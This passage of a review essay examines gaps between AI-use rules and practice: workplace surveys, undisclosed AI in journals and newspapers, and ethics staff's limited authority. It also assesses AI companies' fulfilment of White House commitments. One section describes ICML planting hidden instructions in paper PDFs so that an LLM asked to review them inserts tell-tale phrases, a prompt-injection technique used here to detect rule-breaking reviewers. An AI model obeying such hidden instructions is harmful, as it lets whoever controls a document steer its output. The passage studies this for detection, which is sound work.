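The study does not report how many workers under a ban avoid AI, but the share may be large. Among employees who never use AI at work, 14% gave as a reason that AI tools were off limits or not approved. They make up nearly 4% of all employees, compared with the 6% who report a ban, though some of them may work where AI is not banned outright.

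The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest from the same breakdown that outright bans may be ineffective, but the figures are weak evidence for this. Any use of generative AI breaks the rules under a ban, whereas a worker with no AI policy has to break some other rule to be counted. The rate of rule-breaking among AI users would therefore be higher under a ban even if the ban had persuaded most staff to stop using AI. Some employers may also have introduced bans because staff were already misusing the tools. The university and KPMG also caution against inferring causes from their data.

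In a US press release, KPMG (2025) described 44% of American workers as "knowingly using [AI] improperly at work", but the survey question did not cover what workers knew at the time. According to the same release, half of the US workforce had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

### What other surveys counted

Later surveys by technology and security companies give higher figures. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, reports that 66% of office professionals had used AI tools at work despite believing company policy did not permit them. The survey was for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT systems. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) reports that BlackFog, a security company, found that 49% of employees used AI tools their employer had not approved. Nanji, in *The Use of Unapproved AI Tools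 by Employees*, gives 59%, from a survey by Cybernews, a website that covers computer security and reviews security products.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share | Sponsor's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG, published April 2025 | 32,352 workers in 47 countries | Using AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% of AI users | KPMG sells AI governance services |
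| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | Using AI tools for work that their employer has not approved | 59% | Security news and product reviews |
| BlackFog, published January 2026 | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with more than 500 staff | Using AI tools at work that their employer has not approved | 49% | Sells software to stop data leaving a company |
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | 1,250 office professionals outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US | Using AI tools at work despite believing that company policy did not permit them | 66% | Sells software for managing IT operations |

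PagerDuty's question comes closest to measuring deliberate rule-breaking, because the respondents thought they were doing something forbidden, though they may have been wrong. Janke gives the 66% once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI, which would be fewer people. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* presented the result in its headline as workers "secretly" using "banned" tools, although the question, as Janke describes it, was not about secrecy or an actual ban.

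BlackFog and Cybernews counted any use of unapproved AI tools, which is broader than use that breaks a rule. If a company has never reviewed any AI tools, every employee who uses one is counted, even if no rule forbids it. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes the Cybernews category as tools that companies "haven't formally approved". Agile Brand Guide's *Addressing the Enterprise Risk of Shadow AI in the Workplace* (2025) reports that 23% of employers in the same survey appeared to have no AI policy, so some of the 59% who used unapproved tools were probably breaking no rule.

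All four sponsors can gain from a high figure, because alarmed managers are more likely to become customers. The wording of the questions therefore deserves scrutiny, though the answers may still be accurate. This incentive cannot explain all the differences between surveys. Deloitte also sells advice on AI, yet the figure from its UK survey, almost one in ten, was far lower than PagerDuty's. PagerDuty surveyed only office staff at large companies, where AI is useful for much of the work and formal policies are common.

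### Whether employers know

Breaches by staff, however common, amount to decoupling only where employers tolerate them. The surveys contain some evidence that employers do.

In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about their use of unapproved tools and supported it. Nanji's wording is unclear on whether this means 57% of all respondents or only of those who use such tools. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* treats it as a share of users, which would be about 34% of all respondents. If it were a share of everyone surveyed, nearly every user of unapproved tools would have a supportive manager, which is hard to believe. FinTech Global's *Managers turn blind eye to unapproved AI use* quotes a Cybernews researcher as saying that many managers "quietly give a thumbs-up" to the tools.

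Senior people also seem to use unapproved tools the most. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used them, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. BlackFog found a similar difference in attitudes: 69% of presidents and top executives put speed above privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders, and 78% of senior leaders agreed.

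These results suggest tolerance but do not prove it. A manager who supports an unapproved tool may have the authority to allow it, in which case the worker effectively has permission. An executive may even decide what the company approves. The 93% figure also comes from only some of the roughly 1,000 respondents, so it could reflect few people. If it is roughly right, though, many companies would struggle to claim that their leaders did not know such tools were in use.

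WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* that 78% of the executives wanted to discipline people for shadow AI, though 62% thought its risk was overstated compared with the risk of not using AI. Only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy, and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved.

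When executives want to enforce a rule but seldom explain it and privately consider it less urgent than getting people to use AI, the result looks a lot like ceremonial compliance. The 21% is not an enforcement rate, however, because many workers may have done nothing to warrant a warning. BlackFog's survey measured workers' expectations more directly, and 21% believed their employer would "turn a blind eye" to unapproved tools as long as they finished the work on time.

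PagerDuty's results suggest that employers act more often than WalkMe's results indicate. Of the employees who had used AI outside company policy, 53% received informal feedback and 48% faced formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. If both percentages apply to the whole sample, about 32% of these office workers had faced formal consequences over AI, compared with 21% of WalkMe's workers who had received any warning. Differences between the samples may explain part of this gap.

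None of these studies compares a worker's answers with their manager's answers and their employer's written policy. Such a comparison could show how often companies forbid a tool while managers approve of its use. The current evidence is enough to conclude that some employers tolerate breaches of their AI rules, but not to estimate how many.

### A ban that reviewers had agreed to

Detection studies look for traces of AI in what people write, so they do not depend on people honestly reporting their use. But they can find a breach only where the rule is clear. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI research conference, offered unusually good conditions for such a study in 2026.

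Researchers who submit papers to such conferences often have to review other people's submissions. ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. Policy A forbade any use of them in reviewing, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers stated which policy they wanted, and the conference then told each of them which one applied. Only reviewers who had chosen Policy A, or said they would accept either, were assigned Policy A.

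*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers then set a trap. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling an LLM to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would submit a review containing them. The dictionary yields more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by chance. A person also checked every suspect review, in case the reviewer had noticed the trap and mentioned it.

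The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM but wrote 795 reviews with the help of one. Those reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those under Policy B, which did not impose the ban. The rate among reviewers bound by the ban must have been higher, but the organisers do not give it.

The true number of violations was almost certainly higher too. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Correcting for a success rate of 80% would raise the 795 to about 1,000. That figure still leaves out reviewers who removed the instruction, rewrote the chatbot's text or asked it about the paper without pasting in the reply. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so careful rule-breakers had time to avoid it.

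Some researchers object to the use of hidden prompts. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, Atito calls them a "poor mechanism" that will not solve the larger problems of peer review. Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it. Whether or not the trap was a good remedy, it provides stronger evidence than anything in the surveys that particular people broke a particular promise.

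The ICML case is also a good example of individuals breaking a rule that the organisation itself upheld. After finding the breaches, ICML deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person reviewing on behalf of each paper's authors had broken the ban. Ars Technica likewise enforced its rule by firing its reporter once it knew of the breach.

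### Disclosure rules and silent authors

Scientific journals seldom ban AI, and most ask authors to disclose when they have used it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find, 27 banned authors from using AI, and two allowed it without disclosure.

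He and Bu estimated how much AI writing the journals publish from the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. They adapted a method from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. Chatbots favour some adjectives more than human authors do, so a large collection of abstracts can be treated as a mixture:

observed word frequencies = (1 − α) × human word frequencies + α × AI word frequencies

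The estimate is the value of α, between 0 and 1, that makes the observed words most probable. If α is 0.2, about a fifth of the collection looks like AI writing. The method works only for groups of papers and cannot identify a particular paper as AI-written, so it has no per-paper false positive rate. He and Bu compared their monthly estimates with those from a method based on unexpected increases in word use and found a correlation of 0.98. The correlation with ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, was weaker, at 0.66. Formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers may inflate the estimate.

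AI writing grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. He and Bu's title presents this as a failure, but hardly any of the policies were meant to reduce AI use. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow authors to use AI for writing and editing. The researchers also did not know when each journal introduced its policy, so some of the papers may predate their journal's policy.

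Disclosure is the better test of compliance. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% by early 2025. By then, they estimated that AI use was about 40 times as common as disclosure, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed signs of AI.

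Not all the undisclosed use broke a rule, because some policies exempt light editing. The detection method cannot distinguish a sentence polished with AI from one generated by it. In Bradford's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, Glynn, an outside researcher, blames publishers for such exemptions, which have no clear boundary. The search for disclosures covered the methods and acknowledgments sections, so it may have missed those that a few journals collect through a cover letter or the submission system.

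Even so, requiring disclosure seems to have made little difference. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. If the policies were working, those journals should have published much more than 70% of the papers that disclosed AI use. The comparison is rough, because 76 is a small number and some journals publish far more papers than others. One likely reason is authors' fear that admitting to AI use will count against them, which Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) highlights. Authors who keep quiet rarely face a comparable risk, although ICLR, another large AI conference, has said it will reject papers that use LLMs extensively without disclosing it.

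Whether this is decoupling depends on what journals knew about authors' use of AI. Before studies like this one, an editor could sincerely believe that few authors were using it. That is harder to believe now, and a journal that keeps its disclosure rule but never checks compliance would be keeping the rule only for appearances.

Newspapers differ because most have no public rule on AI use to break. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers, dated June to September 2025, using the commercial AI detector Pangram. Pangram classified 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

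Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so checks on the detector's accuracy are important. The company reports that Pangram wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news articles, and an independent study put the false positive rate at 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when newspapers could hardly have been using chatbots, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 articles. It flagged roughly 17,000.

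A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of sampled articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, but on only 78.4% of those it had classified as AI-generated. The broad finding still holds, but the exact percentage is less certain. The mixed articles are harder to interpret because the detector cannot distinguish a passage drafted by AI from one that a reporter wrote and then tidied up with AI.

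The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 193 did not disclose any AI use. Most of these articles can't be judged against a public policy, because 186 of 200 newspapers sampled didn't have one. Of the rest, 12 allowed AI under stated conditions and two prohibited it. Some newspapers without a public policy may have had private rules.

The figures show that practice is ahead of policy. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at some newspaper chains for AI use, and 81% of weather reports at one, Advance Publications, which discloses its use of AI for weather. Managers probably decided to use AI on that scale. Chains that publish AI writing without a public policy resemble the organisations in Desai's account of reverse decoupling, which carry on a practice but avoid making a formal rule about it. These chains may also just not have written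 a policy yet.

At the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 but only 0.7% of news articles. Veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%, and most of the flagged writers were infrequent contributors, including politicians and executives. A newsroom rule that applies only to staff would not cover these contributors. Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors to declare their AI use on submission.

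### Where answers and traces disagree

Anonymous surveys tend to find more AI use than detectors do. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of journalists said they used AI to edit their work, and about a third said they used it to generate text. In their own data, the detector Pangram flagged work by only 1,453 of 34,608 writers, or 4%. The surveys and the audit covered different journalists, but detectors also often miss light editing, and they can't detect AI used for research if none of its text appears in the article.

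Estimates of AI use in peer review differ in a similar way. AI Productivity reports that more than half of researchers in a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers admitted to using AI for this. It also reports an estimate that AI had produced 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026. ICML's trap caught 1%. The figures differ partly because the survey counted people who had ever used AI, the ICLR estimate counts reviews whether or not they broke a rule, and the trap caught only careless violations of a ban.

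When people have to admit AI use under their own names, detection finds more of it than they disclose. In the journals, detection suggested that about 17% of papers contained AI writing, while 0.43% disclosed it. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 61% of AI users had at some point avoided revealing that they had used AI in their work, which helps explain the gap. People admit AI use in anonymous surveys that they would not admit to an editor or a manager, so an employer that relies on staff to report their own use will probably see very little of it.

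An employer could get a better estimate of AI use against its rules by comparing an anonymous staff survey with records of the AI services its computers connect to. The records would show use that workers had forgotten or preferred not to mention. The survey would pick up some of the use on other devices, including by workers who, as TechRadar reports from the PagerDuty survey, use AI on their personal devices so that their employer will not find out.

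## Interviews and implementation studies inside companies

Many technology companies that publish AI principles also hire staff to apply them to products. Outsiders rarely see what happens to these principles during product development, so researchers have interviewed the staff to find out.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics in 2022. Their description of daily work inside companies is therefore based on what people told them.

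Few colleagues opposed ethics work, and many said they were happy to help. But ethics workers usually had no authority to require changes, so they had to persuade people one at a time. One ethics worker avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help product teams make a better product.

Launch schedules often interfered with ethics work. Product managers controlled the time and money for each project, and company leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams tended to ask for ethics advice late, sometimes after they had trained the model, when large changes were no longer practical. Ethics workers had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage.

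Ethics was hard to measure in companies that rewarded teams for numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement needed proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but never saw evidence that strong. When ethics workers gave engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

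Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships ethics workers relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers whose teams keep changing may never gain the influence that the committed staff in Tilcsik's study built over years.

No formal process ensured that these issues came up, so individuals had to raise them, which sometimes hurt their careers. One interviewee who had started a company's AI ethics work quit because they expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Several said that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, partly because their own experience of discrimination made them feel they had to speak up.

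A small minority described a more formal process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and committee approval for any sensitive use. They mostly liked this arrangement.

### What ethics staff could achieve

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports that formal processes had become more common. It draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 professionals who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Some of their companies had set up pre-release ethics reviews, required documentation, and built fairness measurements into the software that engineers already used for testing. Some reviews had begun as optional and became compulsory once leaders backed them, a modest example of recoupling.

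Even so, the processes often had little effect on products. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ethics staff had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement requires little of the product team, whereas a fix can delay the launch or remove a feature. In one dispute, an ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

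Ethics staff were most persuasive when they could point to the law. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any executive. Ethics staff also presented ethics problems as faults in the product, since a model that works badly for some users is a worse model. During elections or after bad press, product teams accepted changes from ethics staff that they would otherwise have resisted, and some of these emergency fixes grew into longer projects.

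These arguments did not apply to problems that carried no legal risk and would make the product perform worse if fixed. A manager who worked on fairness saw "virtually no way" to get such problems addressed. It was also hard to get attention for problems that affected few users. One engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, but the product team thought it too small to affect its main goals. Another participant's team had worked on transparency and explainability until the company moved it to legal compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version worth releasing.

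Not everyone considered this a failure. Many participants saw their job as supplying information and thought product managers should make the final decision, because those managers also had to consider cost and the benefits to users. This division of labour is reasonable, and it becomes decoupling only if the company has promised that its principles will govern what it releases.

### Ignored principles and ineffective reviews

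In *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, Horneber (2025) reviewed earlier research and concluded that both forms of decoupling, policy–practice and means–ends, help explain why companies implement responsible AI poorly. The interviews contain examples of each. A company has a policy–practice gap if it publishes a fairness principle but gives nobody the time or money to test for unfairness. If staff run the tests but product teams ignore the results, the company has a means–ends gap.

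Late reviews are harder to classify because whether they comply depends on the policy's wording. A review in the final week probably changes little, so it complies with a policy that only requires a review before release but breaks one that says ethics will shape the design.

Most interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described little formal process, while some of those in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had a process that product teams could override. Some companies may have moved from the first problem to the second as they matured, but the samples are small and may cover different companies.

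Horneber also describes two roles among AI practitioners. "Entrepreneurs" try to introduce responsible AI practices and make them routine, while "custodians" protect the existing way of working and so hold the new practices back. The ethics worker who talked about product quality instead of fairness was acting as an entrepreneur. A director interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* looks more like a custodian. The director had never consulted the company's fairness team and saw no need to, because launches already went through reviews. Yet academics had publicly criticised that part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Custodians can be sincere, since the existing checks may look adequate to the people who run them.

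Informal work can also close gaps between policy and practice that official systems leave open. *Striving for Responsible AI*, a case study of one organisation, describes a software platform meant to help govern how staff developed AI. Staff often used simpler, unofficial tools instead. Regular model review meetings, community workshops and standards that staff applied to themselves helped bring daily practice closer to the policy. An auditor who looked only at the platform's records might have greatly underestimated how much oversight was taking place.

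### Engineers who know but cannot act

The fieldwork for both interview studies is more than three years old, but newer research describes much the same obstacles. University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. Alessia Vlasceanu led the research and presented it at a conference as *Who Governs the Builders?*

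The engineers could easily name risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but could not because they lacked the authority, the deadline was too close, or their employer rewarded speed over careful work. Raising concerns could hurt their careers. Vlasceanu concludes that more ethics training for engineers will make little difference unless their working conditions change.

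These results are useful because they come from the people building the products, who report constraints similar to those in the earlier evidence. Most of that evidence came from ethics staff, who might be inclined to blame the builders. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) likewise found that AI practitioners in a range of roles and industries thought their employers put speed and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection. The Manchester announcement does not give the number of engineers who took part, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings.

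CHECKpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports that the Institute of Business Ethics and the training company Acteon interviewed senior leaders about principles for employees' use of AI, and concluded that the gap between principle and practice can be invisible to the organisation. This makes it harder to meet the four-part test for decoupling, which requires showing that the organisation knew of the gap. However, if staff are afraid to report problems, the organisation is partly responsible for what its senior managers don't know.

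### Who agreed to talk

Interviews are good evidence of how a principle can fail to reach a product, but not of how often this happens. The 26 participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* were not a random sample, and they came from only eight companies, so many were describing the same employer. Agreement between the studies makes the mechanisms more credible, though Ahlawat and colleagues borrowed part of their framework from the earlier study and may have been more likely to notice the same things.

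Volunteers may also differ from the people who stay silent. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on 25 interviews, for which more than 150 professionals were contacted. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, and four participants refused to be recorded. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, which would make the companies look worse than they are, but people who know the most damaging facts may be the least free to talk, which would have the opposite effect. It is unclear which effect is larger.

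For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat and colleagues did not seek out legal or policy teams, although participants described lawyers as the people most able to force a change. The study may therefore have missed cases in which a principle prevailed because a lawyer insisted on it. Many participants also said they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions.

Few product managers appear in these studies, though they could provide some of the missing information. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Six people are too few to support an estimate, but their answers are consistent with the ethics workers' complaint of being isolated from product work.

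The researchers withheld company names to protect the people they interviewed, so readers cannot compare an interviewee's account with what the company had published at the time. The interviews can provide unusually good evidence of what employees knew, but they rarely include the dated public promise needed to support a claim of decoupling.

The two main studies also deal mostly with issues such as fairness and transparency, and their interviews took place before the Seoul safety commitments of 2024. Engineers in these studies often got no answer when they asked for a fairness threshold. A frontier safety framework should remove this kind of obstacle because it sets thresholds in advance, but it does not remove the pressure to launch. A safety team's ability to hold back a model still depends on the authority the company gives it.

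### How many firms put principles into practice

Surveys of companies can give a rough idea of how common gaps between policy and practice are. In *Doing versus saying*, Bughin (2025) examined how far large global firms had put a range of responsible AI practices into operation, rather than just announcing or designing them. Only "a fringe of companies" had done so extensively.

Bughin's earlier article *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (Network Readiness Index, 2023) describes what appears to be the same survey. The survey covered more than 1,500 of the world's largest listed companies, in ten major countries, and asked them about ten organisational practices. About 80% had started on some form of trustworthy AI. The average company used four of the ten practices, and 2% used all of them. High-tech companies were no further ahead than others.

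*Doing versus saying* also found that social pressure was linked more to designing responsible AI policies than to implementing them, while competitive pressure was linked more to implementing them. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict the result for social pressure.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that competition weakens ethical oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft even where the formal structures remain. Frimpong relied on company documents, public statements and reports of governance problems, which are weak evidence of how much influence an ethics team had over a decision. But interviewees also described pressure to release products quickly.

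Both findings could be true, but of different companies. Bughin's sample extends far beyond AI developers, and about 30% of the companies in the 2023 account made trustworthy AI a top priority, often to catch up with their peers. Competition may lead a bank to copy a rival's controls, and lead an AI developer to cut testing short so it can release a chatbot sooner.

All these surveys rely on companies' own judgement of their progress, which tends to be generous. The consulting firm BCG (2021) surveyed senior executives at more than 1,000 large organisations and found that 55% of respondents overestimated how mature their responsible AI programme was. In a later survey, BCG (2022) found that 52% of respondents' organisations had a programme, but 79% of those programmes were limited in scale and scope. After its 2025 survey, BCG still described most organisations' efforts as "surface-level".

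Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey of business leaders, conducted with McKinsey in several regions, excluding China. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means that an organisation is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place. Most organisations therefore had a policy in 2025, but the average one had not yet put all the necessary practices in place.

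The survey also asked which AI risks organisations considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. For each risk, dividing the number of organisations mitigating it by the number that considered it relevant gives a rough idea of how often recognising a risk leads to action. This assumes that the organisations mitigating a risk also consider it relevant.

| Risk, 2025 | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Mitigated as a share of relevant |
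|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 66% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64% |

This pattern resembles "minimum viable ethics". Organisations act most consistently on inaccuracy, which makes a product worse, and on risks with legal or security consequences. They act less often on fairness and explainability, and the share mitigating fairness risks fell from 29% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. Priorities may not fully explain the pattern, because explainability is technically difficult and companies may not yet have good tools for controlling autonomous systems.

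Responsibility for AI governance has also moved towards compliance. According to Stanford HAI, risk and compliance departments had primary responsibility in 19% of organisations in 2025, up from 13% a year earlier, compared with 5% for internal audit and ethics. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig found that ethics roles fell from 58% of jobs in what she calls the responsible technology workforce in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles focused on compliance grew to dominate.

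Interviewees and survey respondents named different main obstacles. Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* blamed a lack of support from leadership, but only 14% of respondents to the Stanford and McKinsey survey cited a lack of executive support. Far more cited gaps in knowledge and training (59%) or limited resources (48%). The survey polled business leaders, who are unlikely to blame themselves, while ethics staff may not see what else competes for the budget. The two groups may also be describing the same decision, because an executive's limited budget can look like a lack of support to the employee who asked for the money. Researchers could check by interviewing both groups about the same product launches.

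## Scorecards built from what AI companies disclose

Companies tend to rate their own progress on responsible AI generously, so several outside groups have started grading them. These groups seldom have access to the companies' internal operations and work mostly from documents the companies choose to publish, such as system cards, safety frameworks and blog posts. A low score can therefore mean that a company did too little or just that it didn't disclose enough of what it did.

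### Sixteen companies and 480 judgements

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text. For example, the pledge to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme for detecting insider threats.

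The researchers used only what companies had deliberately published by the end of 2024. They left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents didn't show this or the researchers found none.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, but about half the answers were "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 items by discussion. It attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

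OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average is 53.3% in the published results, but 52%, 53% or 54% in the abstracts of different versions. A count from the study's detailed results shows that scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Judgements | Zeros | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 64 | 5 | 92% |
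| Publish reports on new models | 112 | 40 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 64 | 29 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 64 | 30 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 48 | 31 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 48 | 31 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 32 | 21 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 48 | 37 | 23% |
| All eight | 480 | 224 | 53% |

The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 companies at zero. This is lower than the average in the detailed results because those results give Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among the 11 zeros. Giving Palantir zero would lower the overall average by less than a point.

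### How many promises could be broken

An average of 53.3% means that Wang and colleagues found enough public evidence for 256 of the 480 items. If the companies' documents are true and the researchers read them correctly, the companies had done at least those 256 things. The share they had failed to do is then at most:

100% − 53.3% = 46.7%

This figure is an upper limit on broken promises, not an estimate of them. Companies may have done many of the other 224 things without telling the public, and seven of the eight commitments did not require public disclosure. The study therefore does not show that AI companies broke nearly half their promises to the White House.

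The exception is the commitment to publish reports on new models. A company that promised to publish something and did not has broken its promise, whatever it did in private. This commitment accounts for 40 of the zeros, or about 8% of all the judgements, so the true share of unfulfilled items could be anywhere between about 8% and 47%. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the commitment covers only models more powerful than earlier ones, and some of the scored models may not have qualified.

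The ceiling may also be too low, because some points were easy to earn. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eight companies got full marks for helping users to recognise AI-generated sound and images because they make no audio or image models. Leaving out those 32 points and the judgements behind them lowers the average to 50% and raises the ceiling to 50%.

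### When silence is reasonable

A score of zero on this commitment is weak evidence of poor security. A company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights, since the description could help someone steal them. It may also have no right to reveal information it shared with a government or another company. Some signatories develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect.

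Saying nothing at all is harder to justify. Each of the three points for weight security went to at least one company. Anthropic states that it has an insider-risk programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft both mention secure research environments and access controls. Other companies could probably disclose as much without making their weights easier to steal. Doing so would raise their scores, but outsiders would still have only the companies' word that the safeguards exist.

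A lack of disclosure is stronger evidence of inaction when the commitment is to reward people for reporting flaws, because such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and most of them probably had no scheme that clearly covered AI. Salesforce, one of the eight, had publicly said that its existing bug bounty programme met the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. They also rejected Meta's claim to have shared information on risks by publishing material about its models, since they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

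Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required evidence that a team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. This result is consistent with what ethics staff told interviewers about their lack of authority, but does not confirm it, because companies rarely publish who can overrule whom.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also want commitments to fit each company's role, so that a firm that hardly develops models does not promise to protect model weights. They want the public to be able to verify compliance, for instance through a report each company publishes six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each, though they do not treat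 the page as proof of compliance.

### Early and late signatories

The scores are another rough test of the prediction that companies joining a pledge late will do less to carry it out. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Apple, which joined in July 2024, scored 13%, but it had only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The first two groups both had more than 15 months, and the researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its business better.

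Size could also explain the difference. Six of the seven original signatories are large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that joined in September. Large developers have more staff to write system cards and more reason to publish them, so they could score well even if they kept their promises no better than anyone else.

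The scores cannot show whether companies keep promises more often when outsiders can check. Companies did score much higher on public reporting than on weight security, which is consistent with that idea. But the scoring counts only public evidence, so it would produce the same gap even if every company guarded its weights perfectly.

### Grades from a panel of experts

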